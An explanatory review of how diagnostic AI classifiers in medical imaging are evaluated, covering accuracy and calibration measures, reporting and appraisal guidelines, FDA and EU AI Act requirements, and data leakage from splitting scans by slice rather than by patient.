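# Reliable and auditable clinical AI: what current recommendations ask of developers of diagnostic classifiers

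## What a diagnostic classifier does and how its performance is measured

A diagnostic classifier is a computer model that uses a patient's data to estimate whether the patient has a particular disease now. A prognostic model estimates what will happen to the patient later. The data for a diagnostic classifier may be blood results or written records, but much of the work concerns images, such as CT scans that may show a clot in the lungs or bleeding inside the skull, and chest X-rays that may show thinning bone. The classifier's output is a probability of disease, or a label based on it, and informs the next step, such as ordering another test, referring the patient or operating.

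Researchers now produce very large numbers of medical prediction models. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for judging how well studies of such models were carried out, attributes this partly to how easy the models have become to develop, and reports that reviews over two decades have found most published models to be of poor quality. Guidelines and regulators have responded by asking developers for more evidence, most of which rests on a few standard measures.

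### From labelled scans to a probability

Developers train most diagnostic classifiers by supervised learning, which means giving an algorithm many labelled examples. For an imaging classifier, each example is a scan, stored as a grid of brightness values, with a label such as "disease" or "no disease". The label comes from the reference standard, the diagnosis that the study takes as true. *Deep learning workflow in radiology*, a primer for radiologists, gives options for the reference standard that include tissue examined under a microscope, follow-up examinations, a different kind of scan and the patient's eventual outcome. If expert readers supply the labels, developers have to decide how many readers to use and how to settle disagreements.

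The choice of reference standard matters because the classifier learns to reproduce it, mistakes included. *The problem with the 'truth'* discusses at length the difficult case of endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. Surgery, with or without laboratory examination of the tissue, has been the historical standard for this disease, but it has known limitations. If one radiologist labels the MRI scans instead, the model learns that radiologist's opinion. Testing the model against more labels from the same radiologist will not reveal the radiologist's errors, because agreement with the radiologist counts as a correct answer.

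During training, the algorithm produces a probability for each scan, compares it with the label, and adjusts its parameters to reduce the error. It repeats this over many passes through the data. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* (Basile, Villaschi and colleagues, 2026) describes a common division of patients into about 70% for training, 20% for tuning and 10% for testing. Tuning means choosing settings that are not learned in training, such as the size of the network. Computer scientists call the tuning patients the "validation set", while medical researchers generally use "validation" to mean measuring a model's performance. The test patients' data should not be used until training and tuning are finished.

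Developers hold some patients back to check for overfitting, where a model does very well on the patients it learned from and poorly on new ones. Basile and colleagues give the example of a model trained to detect hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, on scans from a single specialist centre. The model may learn artefacts of that centre's scanner instead of features of the disease.

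### The example cohort and its two-by-two table

In an invented example, a hospital has scanned 120 patients, 40 with the disease and 80 without. Scanner A imaged 80 of them, 28 with the disease, and scanner B imaged the other 40, 12 with the disease. To measure performance fairly, the developers score each patient with a version of the model that was not trained on that patient. They label a patient positive when the model's predicted probability of disease is at least 25%, a cut-off called the decision threshold.

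| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier positive | 34 | 24 | 58 |
| Classifier negative | 6 | 56 | 62 |
| Total | 40 | 80 | 120 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the classifier labels positive, here 34 of 40, or 85%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it labels negative, here 56 of 80, or 70%. Both are calculated for patients grouped by their true diagnosis, which is unknown when the scan comes in. A doctor interpreting a result needs the predictive values, which are calculated for patients grouped by the classifier's result. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive results that are correct, here 34 of 58, or 59%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative results that are correct, here 56 of 62, or 90%.

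Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the classifier labels correctly, is 75%. This is only 8 percentage points higher than the 67% that labeling every patient healthy would achieve.

All these figures are calculated at a single threshold. Lowering it lets the classifier catch more disease but also causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against 1 minus specificity at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The example classifier's 40 diseased and 80 healthy patients form 3,200 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient, and it ranks 2,720 of them correctly, so its AUC is 0.85. Random scoring would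 give 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

The choice of threshold is a medical question. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains that a threshold implies how many false alarms are acceptable for each case found. A threshold of 25% means accepting up to three, and a threshold of 10% up to nine. A simple check on usefulness, called net benefit, subtracts false alarms from cases found at that rate. At the 25% threshold, the classifier in the example cohort finds 34 cases and raises 24 false alarms. The false alarms offset 8 of the cases, which leaves a net gain of 26. Calling everyone positive would find all 40 cases but raise 80 false alarms, for a net gain of about 13, so using the classifier is better.

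A popular alternative is the Youden index, which picks the threshold where sensitivity plus specificity is highest. Van Calster and colleagues reject it because it treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad, which they say is almost never true in medicine. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for radiologists (Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues, 2025), warns against using it uncritically for the same reason.

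### Ranking patients is not the same as getting the probability right

The AUC measures discrimination, which is how well the model ranks patients with the disease above those without it. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match the observed frequency of disease. When a well-calibrated model gives patients a 20% probability of disease, about 20% of them have it.

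Van Calster and colleagues show that a model can rank patients well and still give inaccurate probabilities. Their example is ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women who had taken no part in its development, ADNEX reached an AUC of 0.91, yet 434 of the women had a malignant tumour, 23% more than the model's probabilities added up to. At the recommended threshold of 10%, it classified 414 of the malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 benign ones as high risk. Van Calster and colleagues then adjusted the probabilities with a simple formula that kept the ranking the same. Sensitivity rose and specificity fell, but the AUC did not change because it depends only on the ranking. They also point out that if every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91, but even women at extremely high risk would be advised against the more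 extensive operation.

### The same classifier where the disease is rarer

A third of the patients in the example cohort have the disease. That is plausible for a hospital clinic to which other doctors refer suspicious cases, and far too high for most other places. Suppose a second hospital uses the classifier, unchanged, on 2,000 patients of whom 5% have the disease. With the same sensitivity, it finds 85 of the 100 diseased patients. With the same specificity, it raises false alarms for 570 of the 1,900 others. The PPV is therefore 85 out of 655, or 13%, down from 59%. The general formula is:

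PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease. The NPV moves the other way, from 90% to 99%. There are now almost seven false alarms for each case found, when the 25% threshold was meant to allow three at most. By the hospital's own exchange rate, it would do better to call nobody positive.

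The model's predicted probabilities are also wrong in the second hospital. If the model was well calibrated in the first hospital and only prevalence differs, a patient it scores at 25% in the second has a true probability of disease of about 3%.

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alerts when the disease is rare. Klontzas and colleagues give the example of a commercial tool for finding unsuspected lung clots, which has a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%. In a centre where 3% of patients have such a clot, 63% of its alerts are false. Studies for regulatory approval commonly include about 50% diseased patients to keep their size manageable, and at that prevalence only about 5% of the alerts would be false. *Advancing diagnostic equity through artificial intelligence chest radiograph screening for osteoporosis* reports that, in people under 50, a tool that reads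 chest X-rays for osteoporosis had an AUC between 0.94 and 0.99, but its PPV among the women was only 6.7% to 11.1%. That analysis was exploratory, but the pattern matches what the formula predicts.

Whether a low PPV matters depends on what an alert leads to. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* reports a PPV of 49.6% to 60.8% for tools that detect bleeding inside the skull, when used on unselected emergency patients. Its authors consider the false alarms manageable because an alert only moves a scan up the radiologist's queue. The same PPV would be hard to defend if an alert led directly to treatment.

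The calculation for the second hospital also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same there, which is often optimistic. Patients in a low-prevalence setting tend to have earlier and subtler disease, and Klontzas and colleagues warn that shifts in the data and in how radiologists respond to alerts may make real performance worse.

Specialists disagree about which summary measure best avoids this trap. Klontzas and colleagues strongly recommend the F1 score over accuracy when fewer than 40% of patients have the disease. F1 is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, and in the example it drops from 0.69 in the first hospital to 0.23 in the second. Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures and found that only F1 failed both of their criteria. A model with wrong probabilities can score higher on F1 than one with correct probabilities, and F1 mixes statistical performance with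 clinical value without weighing the harms of each error. Van Calster and colleagues have the stronger argument, because F1 adds only sensitivity to false alarms in low-prevalence settings, and the PPV already supplies that in a form a doctor can interpret.

### Why a good AUC does not settle whether to trust a tool

The example classifier's AUC of 0.85 is respectable but leaves out most of what a hospital needs to know. The classifier could still perform much worse on scanner B, which contributed only 12 of the 40 diseased patients, and it could have partly learned to recognise the scanner. *Beyond AUC*, a guide for cancer doctors, advises against treating a model as ready for the clinic if it has a high AUC but poor calibration and no net benefit. Current recommendations go further, and much of what they ask falls under four demands. Reliability means the tool keeps its performance when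 scanners, protocols, operators or patients vary. Calibration means its probabilities match the frequency of disease that doctors observe. Explainability means it gives clinically meaningful information about why it produced its output. Auditability means an outsider can reconstruct from records how people built, tested, changed and used the tool. This depends on what *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes as the availability, accessibility and traceability of data, decisions and processes.

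### Why imaging cohorts are small

Meeting these demands requires many patients, and imaging studies seldom have them. In *Analysis of the sample size used in clinical MRI studies*, Bögerl, Laun and colleagues (2025) reviewed 734 patient studies that one leading MRI journal published between 2020 and 2023. The median study had 74.5 patients. Studies using machine learning were larger, with a median of 226, but some had only a handful. Of all the studies, 10.6% included more than one centre. A single-hospital cohort of 120 patients is therefore quite ordinary, and close to the median of 129 for studies that reused existing scans. The median for studies that recruited new patients was 41.

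One reason is that each extra scan takes staff time and money and burdens people who may be seriously ill, so Bögerl and colleagues regard an unnecessarily large study as an ethical problem in itself. Another is that some conditions are rare. *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images* points out that even a large centre needs a long time to gather a representative set of scans for conditions such as cardiac amyloidosis, in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart.

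Scans are of little use for supervised learning until experts label them. Outlining a brain tumour slice by slice in three dimensions is slow, and *A review of deep learning for brain tumor analysis in MRI* reports that readers often differ considerably in what they mark. On a fixed budget, a hospital that pays for several readers per scan gets better labels but fewer labelled scans.

Pooling scans from many hospitals would help with most of this, but privacy rules make it difficult. The same review ranks patient privacy and consent as the most important barriers to sharing images widely. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation treats health data as a special category and requires an explicit legal basis for any processing. Consent is one such basis, but it is often unfeasible to obtain for large historical collections. *Microaneurysm segmentation under out-of-domain generalization*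 describes this difficulty for leukemic retinopathy, a rare eye complication of leukaemia for which annotated images are already scarce.

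## The guidance documents and what each one asks for

The four demands appear in many documents, most of which have no legal force. *AI in Healthcare*, in which a team summarizes its own systematic review, counts 26 reporting guidelines for medical AI. Twelve each cover a single medical field, 20 deal with research done before clinical evaluation, and none serves as a universal standard.

The documents also do different jobs. Reporting guidelines list what a paper should disclose. Appraisal tools are questions for judging how well researchers carried out a study. Good-practice guidelines, such as FUTURE-AI, describe how to build and run a tool. Regulations set out what a company must do before selling one. Meeting one standard does not imply meeting another. Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues (2026), in *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, point out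 that a thorough paper can describe a badly designed study. If the developers of the example classifier had tuned it on their test patients and said so, their paper would satisfy a reporting guideline on that point, but the performance figures would probably still overstate how well the classifier works.

Most of the guidelines come from a Delphi process, in which a panel of experts rates candidate items over several rounds and sees the group's ratings between rounds. The process establishes which items experts agree are important, but it does not test whether developers who follow the guideline build better classifiers.

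### What a paper should disclose

TRIPOD+AI is the reporting guideline for diagnostic and prognostic prediction models. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) replaced a 2015 checklist that dealt mainly with regression, the traditional statistical method for building such models. The new checklist has 27 main items, divided into 52 subitems, and applies to any modelling method.

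Authors should describe who will use the model and at what point in a patient's care. They should justify the number of patients and any decision threshold. They should name the measures they used, such as discrimination, calibration and clinical utility, and report performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. They should give enough detail for an outsider to run the model on a new patient, and state whether the protocol, data and code are available.

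In the example study, reporting the AUC of 0.85 would satisfy only a small part of this checklist. The developers would also have to explain why they studied 120 patients and chose a threshold of 25%. But the checklist only requires disclosure. A team that never wrote a study protocol can satisfy the protocol item by saying so, and developers need to report differences in performance between hospitals only if they examined them. Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI does not prescribe how to develop or test a model and is not a tool for judging quality. The checklist has no item on explaining the model's outputs.

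Collins and colleagues began with 65 candidate items. The first Delphi round, in 2021, had 170 respondents, and the second had 200. Items went forward if at least 70% of respondents rated them desirable or essential. An item on involving patients and the public reached 69%, but the steering group kept it for discussion at the July 2022 consensus meeting, which 28 people attended, and it is now item 19. The panel was international, but 145 of the 200 second-round respondents came from the United Kingdom, the United States, the Netherlands and Canada, and only one came from Africa.

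STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, which compare a test's results with a reference standard. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published it in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (September 2025). They added 18 new or modified items to the 2015 version of STARD, after a literature review, a survey of experts, work with patients and the public, a Delphi process with more than 240 participants and a consensus meeting.

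The additions cover details specific to algorithms that a general checklist for medical tests leaves out. According to Kachmar and colleagues, these include where the data came from and how the researchers divided them, which version of the model they tested, the conditions they ran it under, and how they turned its output into a diagnosis. Sounderajah and colleagues also ask authors to address algorithmic bias and fairness. They do not list calibration or explainability among the themes they name.

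CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, goes into more detail about the images. It appeared in 2020 with 42 items, modelled on STARD, and a 2024 update expanded it to 44. *Performance of Commercial Deep Learning-Based Radiation Dose Optimization Software in Pediatric Radiology*, a review that applied the 2024 version, lists criteria that include the protocol for acquiring the images, the reasons for choosing the reference standard, and how far readers agreed with each other and with themselves. The criteria also include the level at which researchers separated their training and test data, because scans of the same patient can end up in both sets if the researchers split the data by image.

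CLAIM also covers external validation, robustness, uncertainty and methods for explainability, and all of these appear in the CLAIM assessment in *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*. On explainability, CLAIM is therefore closer to the four demands than TRIPOD+AI is, but it is weaker on calibration, for which it has no separate item.

Reviewers often turn CLAIM into a score, although it was not intended as one. The 2024 version allows the answers "yes", "no" and "not applicable". Kachmar and colleagues note that each "not applicable" raises the proportion of items a paper appears to satisfy without any change to the paper. They recommend reporting the results item by item and not setting a threshold for a "good" study.

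### When to use STARD-AI and when to use TRIPOD+AI

The scopes of the two guidelines overlap because a diagnostic classifier is both a medical test and a prediction model. Kachmar and colleagues separate them by what the study sets out to evaluate. The diagnostic accuracy guidance covers studies that treat the classifier as a test and measure how often its results at a fixed cut-off agree with the reference standard. The prediction model guidance covers studies of how researchers developed a model or how well its predictions perform. A prediction model study that leaves out calibration still falls under the prediction model guidance, though the omission is a weakness.

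The example study falls into both categories. Its developers built a model, which calls for TRIPOD+AI, and also report its sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold, which calls for STARD-AI. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* (Barioni, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing by the study's main objective and combining guidelines where one is not enough. It treats CLAIM as the basic checklist for most imaging studies that are not clinical trials.

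For a first study on 120 patients, TRIPOD+AI is the better starting point, with CLAIM for the details of the scans. Such a study mainly describes how the developers built the model, and TRIPOD+AI has items on model building, sample size and calibration, where small studies are most likely to have problems. STARD-AI suits a later study in which a hospital tests a finished version of the classifier at a fixed threshold. If the hospital then randomly assigns patients or doctors to work with or without the tool, CONSORT-AI covers the trial report.

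### Appraising the study itself

PROBAST+AI is an appraisal tool that researchers, journal reviewers, hospitals and regulators can use. Moons and colleagues published it in March 2025 to replace the 2019 version, which had 20 questions. The new version has 34 questions, 16 about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Both sets cover the participants and data sources, the predictors (the information the model uses), the outcome and the analysis.

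Moons and colleagues separate development from evaluation because the two can fail in different ways. They compare a model to a drug, which is manufactured once but can be tested many times. Poor development produces a poor model, which the tool rates as a concern about quality. Poor evaluation produces a misleading estimate of how good the model is, which the tool rates as a risk of bias. The estimate for a badly built model can therefore be trustworthy if the evaluation is careful, while a careless evaluation can make a well-built model look better or worse than it is.

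They also distinguish bias from imprecision. Bias is a systematic error that a larger study with the same flaw would repeat. Imprecision is wide uncertainty from testing few patients. A cohort of 120 patients can give an unbiased estimate that is too imprecise to act on.

Assessors answer each question with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information", or mark it as not applicable. A "no" is a warning but does not automatically give the whole domain a bad rating. One question is whether the developers relied on what Moons and colleagues call apparent performance, which is performance on the training patients. The developers in the example study did not, because they kept each patient out of the model that scored that patient. Another question is whether researchers who reuse their cohort in this way repeated every development step each time. For the example study, the answer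 would be "no" if the developers had chosen the model's settings once, using all 120 patients.

One question is whether the people who determined the outcome did so without using or knowing the predictors. The answer depends on the reference standard. It is "yes" if a pathologist made the diagnosis from tissue without seeing the scan, and "no" if a radiologist made it from the same scan that the classifier reads, because the scan is the predictor.

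Assessors have some discretion in combining their judgements on the four domains into an overall rating. Moons and colleagues allow them to change a rating from high to low risk of bias for a model without external validation, if the developers used a large dataset and validated the model internally. A study of 120 patients would be unlikely to qualify.

The tool began with a survey of more than 50 researchers who had used the 2019 version in a review of covid-19 models. The survey produced 26 candidate questions. Three Delphi rounds followed, with 95, 144 and 131 respondents, and a question needed at least 80% agreement to be accepted. Twenty-six people then settled the remaining points at a meeting in October 2023.

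The corresponding appraisal tool for studies of diagnostic accuracy is QUADAS-3, released in 2026. Assessors apply it to a single accuracy estimate, such as the example classifier's sensitivity and specificity at 25%, not to the whole study. At the end of September 2026, Kachmar and colleagues found no final version of QUADAS-AI, a planned extension for AI, although at least one published review already describes its assessment as QUADAS-AI.

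### FUTURE-AI and its two grades

*FUTURE-AI* covers the tool itself, from its design to its use in hospitals, whereas reporting guidelines and appraisal tools apply to studies. The guideline (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023), published in the BMJ in February 2025, sets out 30 practices. Of these, 23 fall under six principles whose initials spell FUTURE: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. Universality means that the tool works outside the setting in which its developers built it. The other seven practices are general, and include protecting patients' data and planning the evaluation.

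The consortium began with small working groups from five European research projects on medical imaging, which produced 55 recommendations. After seven rounds of feedback, it had grown to 117 experts from 50 countries, and fewer than 5% of them disagreed with any of the 30 practices in the final vote. Agreement was high partly because the consortium had dropped contested recommendations. It discarded those that named specific methods, which had drawn much of the criticism. It also dropped a proposal that third parties should carry out clinical evaluations, because members thought it impractical on a large scale, especially where resources are limited. The remaining practices are broad and leave developers to choose the methods.

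Each of the 30 practices is graded "recommended" or "highly recommended", once for tools at the research stage and once for tools that developers intend to deploy, so none is compulsory. Thirteen are highly recommended at the research stage, and 26 are for tools intended for deployment.

Reliability is equally important at both stages. Developers of a research model should already identify the likely sources of variation in the data, train on representative data, and test the model's robustness to variation. For the example classifier, this would mean comparing its performance on scanner A and scanner B. Testing on external data or at several sites is also highly recommended for research models. Lekadir and colleagues exempt tools for a single hospital from clinical evaluation at several sites, but they still ask for a technical test on data separate from the training data. The developers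 of the example classifier could therefore not fully follow the guideline using only their own 120 patients.

Most practices that support auditability become more important as a tool approaches use. Documentation is highly recommended from the start, while risk management, periodic audits, usage logs and assigned responsibilities are recommended for research tools and highly recommended for deployable ones.

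For explainability, Lekadir and colleagues highly recommend at both stages that developers define with future users whether they need explanations and of what kind. Testing the explanations with those users is only recommended, even for a deployable tool. No separate practice covers calibration. Lekadir and colleagues ask for calibrated estimates of uncertainty as part of quality control, and they mention calibration as a remedy if a tool performs worse at a new site.

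### The FDA's draft and the international principles

In the United States, a company generally needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a diagnostic classifier as a medical device. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on what companies should include in their applications for devices with AI functions. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026 and is on the agency's list of guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

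The draft covers a device's whole life. It asks the company to describe the device and its users, the data, how it developed and validated the model, and how it plans to monitor performance after sale. The company should keep the test data separate from the development data and report performance with confidence intervals, both overall and for relevant subgroups of patients. It should also explain how it set any thresholds and how it calibrated the model's output, if it did. The draft addresses explainability mainly through transparency, meaning clear information for users about what the device does, how well it performs and what its limits are.

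FDA guidance, even when final, sets out the agency's current thinking and is not law, so a company may meet the underlying legal requirements in another way. In practice, guidance carries more weight than a journal checklist because the agency that writes it also decides on the application. A company that departs from it has to persuade the agency that its alternative is as good.

The FDA also helped write a shorter international text, the Good Machine Learning Practice principles. It published ten principles with the Canadian and British regulators in October 2021, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum issued its own final version in January 2025. The principles recommend that developers use data that represent the intended patients, keep training and test sets independent, test the device under clinically relevant conditions, monitor it after release, and give users clear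 information, including the basis for a decision when it is available. The principles have no legal force, set no numerical standards, and do not specifically address calibrated probabilities.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the only document here that will turn several of the four demands into legal duties specific to AI. It became law in 2024 and places its heaviest obligations on "high-risk" systems. These obligations fall mainly on the provider, the company or institution that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

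Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must state in the instructions the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The Act sets no minimum AUC or sensitivity, so the appropriate level depends on the intended use.

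Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the system to be transparent enough for the hospital or doctor to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must describe the system's intended purpose, its limits and, where applicable, the features that help to explain its output. Article 13 does not require an explanation for every patient. Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before selling the system, and Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events automatically. Other articles cover risk management, data quality and human oversight.

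#### Which medical devices count as high-risk

As adopted in 2024, the Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the AI is either the device itself or a safety component of it, and EU device law also requires an independent body to assess the device before it goes on sale. Whether the AI counts as high-risk therefore depends on the device's class.

The Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa, or in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software in any of these classes needs an independent assessment. Nearly every commercial classifier that reads scans for disease would therefore be high-risk, including the example classifier if its developers decided to sell it. Software that works on blood or tissue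 samples comes under a separate regulation, which requires an independent assessment for classes B, C and D.

These obligations do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the start date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The rules for medical devices may change again before then, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these devices to another part of the Act, where the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly.

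Until then, device law is the main constraint on companies. The Medical Device Regulation already requires software to be repeatable, reliable and able to perform as its intended use demands. The AI Act adds specific duties on logs, data and transparency.

#### Research models and tools that hospitals build

The Act does not apply to AI systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on sale or into use, except testing under real-world conditions. Developers who train a classifier on 120 existing scans and publish the results are therefore outside the Act, but data protection law still applies to the scans. The exemptions no longer cover the classifier once doctors start to use its output in caring for patients.

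The Medical Device Regulation allows hospitals and other health institutions to make and use their own devices, including classifiers built for their own patients, without an independent assessment. They still have to meet the general safety and performance requirements, work under a quality management system, and justify why no equivalent device on the market would meet their patients' needs. They may not pass the device on to another legal entity.

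Because no independent body assesses such a device, it does not meet the second condition for high-risk status. On the Act's 2024 wording, a hospital could use the example classifier on its own patients without meeting the high-risk obligations, but a company selling the same classifier would have to meet them. However, the Act separately lists emergency triage of patients as high-risk, so a tool that decides who gets emergency care first could be subject to these obligations no matter who built it.

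### The documents against the four demands

In the table, "required" means the law imposes a duty, "recommended" means a voluntary document includes the point, and "absent" means a document has no specific provision on it.

| Document | Reliability | Calibration | Explainability | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Recommended: report performance in subgroups, and across hospitals if examined | Recommended | Absent | Recommended: protocol, data, code and model details |
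| STARD-AI (2025) | Recommended: data sources, bias and fairness | Absent from its stated themes | Absent from its stated themes | Recommended: model version and origin of the data |
| CLAIM (2024) | Recommended: robustness and external testing | Absent as a separate item | Recommended: report any method used | Recommended: data, software and training details |
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Recommended: representative data and no leakage | Recommended | Absent | Absent |
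| FUTURE-AI (2025) | Highly recommended at both stages | Recommended for research tools and highly recommended for deployable ones, within quality control | Highly recommended to define the need, recommended to test with users | Documentation highly recommended at both stages, logs and audits mainly for deployable tools |
| Good Machine Learning Practice (2025) | Recommended | Absent | Recommended when available | Recommended |
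| FDA draft (2025) | Recommended | Recommended: explain any calibration | Recommended, as clear information for users | Recommended |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems from 2 August 2028 | Required | Absent | Required in part: users must be able to interpret the output | Required: technical documentation and logs |

Calibration has the weakest legal backing of the four demands. A provider could meet the AI Act's duty to declare accuracy by reporting a correct AUC, even if the classifier's probabilities are badly wrong. The body assessing the device might still object that it does not perform as intended, particularly if the classifier shows doctors a percentage. But the Act does not direct that body to check calibration, whereas the voluntary PROBAST+AI does.

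## Testing on separate patients, scanners and hospitals

Most of the guidance documents recommend testing a classifier on patients it has not learned from, but leave the details to developers. Developers usually split the patients, build the model on one part, measure it on the other, fix a final version and test that version at another hospital. A common mistake is data leakage, in which information from the test patients reaches the model during development and makes it look better than it is. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) lists three forms of leakage in image classification: copies of the same image on both sides of the split, different images of the same patient on both sides, and the use of test data to choose or tune the model.

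PROBAST+AI has a question on whether developers repeated every development step in resampling and, for studies with separate training and test sets, another on whether there is evidence that they avoided leakage. A "yes" to either question depends on many small decisions about the data.

### Split by patient, not by image

An MRI or CT scan is a stack of slices, and many classifiers read one slice at a time. If each of the 120 patients in the example cohort has 20 slices, the developers have 2,400 images and may be tempted to treat them as separate examples. Suppose they put a random 20% of the slices in the test set. The chance that all 20 of a patient's slices land in the training set is 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1%, so nearly all the patients would have slices in both sets. Neighbouring slices of one head look almost alike, so the model can match a test slice to the same patient's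 training slices and output the label it learned for that patient.

To measure how much this matters, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, trained three convolutional neural networks, a standard type of model for images, to distinguish people with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people. They evaluated each network once with the data split by person and once with the MRI slices split at random. Half of the people in each dataset were healthy, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

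| Data | Accuracy, split by patient | Accuracy, split by slice |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, two sets of 200 people | 66–70% | 94–99% |
| Alzheimer's disease, 34 people | 54–57% | 99% |
| Parkinson's disease, 200 people | 47–48% | 94–96% |
| Parkinson's disease, 34 people | 43–54% | 93–98% |
| Alzheimer's scans with random labels, 200 people | 49–53% | 94–96% |

For the last row, Yagis and colleagues assigned the labels at random, so the labels had no relation to the scans. The networks still reached about 95% accuracy when slices from the same person appeared in both the training and test sets. The Parkinson's networks had apparently learned nothing useful either, although a paper using the slice-level split would have reported near-perfect diagnosis. Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that their networks overfitted heavily and that better control of overfitting might have narrowed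 the gap between the slice-level and patient-level results.

The gap is smaller when the disease is easier to see. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, used a public collection of 3,064 slices from 233 patients with three kinds of brain tumour. They trained four networks under both kinds of split, keeping the size and tumour mix of each test group the same. Balanced accuracy, the percentage of each tumour type classified correctly, averaged across the three types, was 92 to 95% with the patient split and 97 to 98% with the slice split. The slice split also made calibration look better. For one network, the average difference between confidence and accuracy was 3.2 percentage points with the patient split and 0.3 with the slice split.

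Li and Oluwadare then tested whether the networks were recognising individual patients. They kept the test slices fixed and added training slices either from the test patients or from other patients with the same tumour type. Only one of the five planned comparisons showed a clear effect, and they could not tell whether the networks were recognising patients or picking up shared anatomy or scanner settings. The distinction matters little to developers, because a new patient will not share any of these with the training set.

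Public datasets can come with images of the same patient in both the training and test sets. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined a popular collection that includes many of the same tumour slices. Of its 1,600 official test images, 201 could be traced to an original patient, and 95.5% of those had another slice of the same patient in the training set. Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, audited the same collection, whose curator had announced in February 2026 that the new version was free of duplicates. They searched for copies, including mirrored and rotated ones, and found one in the training set for 1,269 of the 1,600 test images. When they kept each patient on one side of the split, accuracy was 3 to 8 percentage points lower than in their earlier evaluation, which had grouped only the duplicates they knew of then.

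The same rule applies to other kinds of image. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) warns that a random split can put a patient's left eye in the training set and the right eye in the test set. In pathology, laboratories cut each digital slide into thousands of small tiles, and *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) cites an experiment in which having tiles from the same patient in both the training and test sets inflated performance by up to 41 percentage points. The developers of the example classifier should therefore assign the 120 patients to groups first, then put all of each patient's slices, repeat scans and follow-up visits in that patient's group.

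### Fit every step on the training patients only

Splitting by patient is not enough if the developers have already used all the patients to prepare the data. Many classifiers work from features, measurements that software computes from the scan, such as the volume of an organ or the texture of a lesion. Developers typically rescale each feature by its mean and standard deviation (normalisation), correct for differences between scanners (harmonisation), keep the most useful features (feature selection) and tune the model. The settings and choices made in each step depend on the data, so developers should make them using only the training part.

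Feature selection shows why the cohort should be split first. Suppose the developers compute 1,000 features for each of the 120 patients, and none of the features is related to the disease. About 10 will still differ between the diseased and healthy patients at the 1% significance level by chance. If the developers pick those 10 using all 120 patients and then split the cohort, the test patients will show the same chance differences because their data helped to create them. The classifier will then seem to work on patients it was not trained on.

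Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, tested validation methods on pure noise. They generated 50 random features for simulated participants, half in each of two classes, so an unbiased evaluation should give 50% accuracy. They varied the number of participants from 20 to 1,000 and repeated each simulation 50 times with two types of model. In their ordinary cross-validation, they selected features and tuned the model on all participants, then split the data into ten parts and tested on each part in turn. The accuracy was well above 50%, especially in small samples, and was still too high with 1,000 participants. When they selected features and tuned the model separately within each training set, the accuracy did not differ significantly from 50% at 96.5% of the sample sizes.

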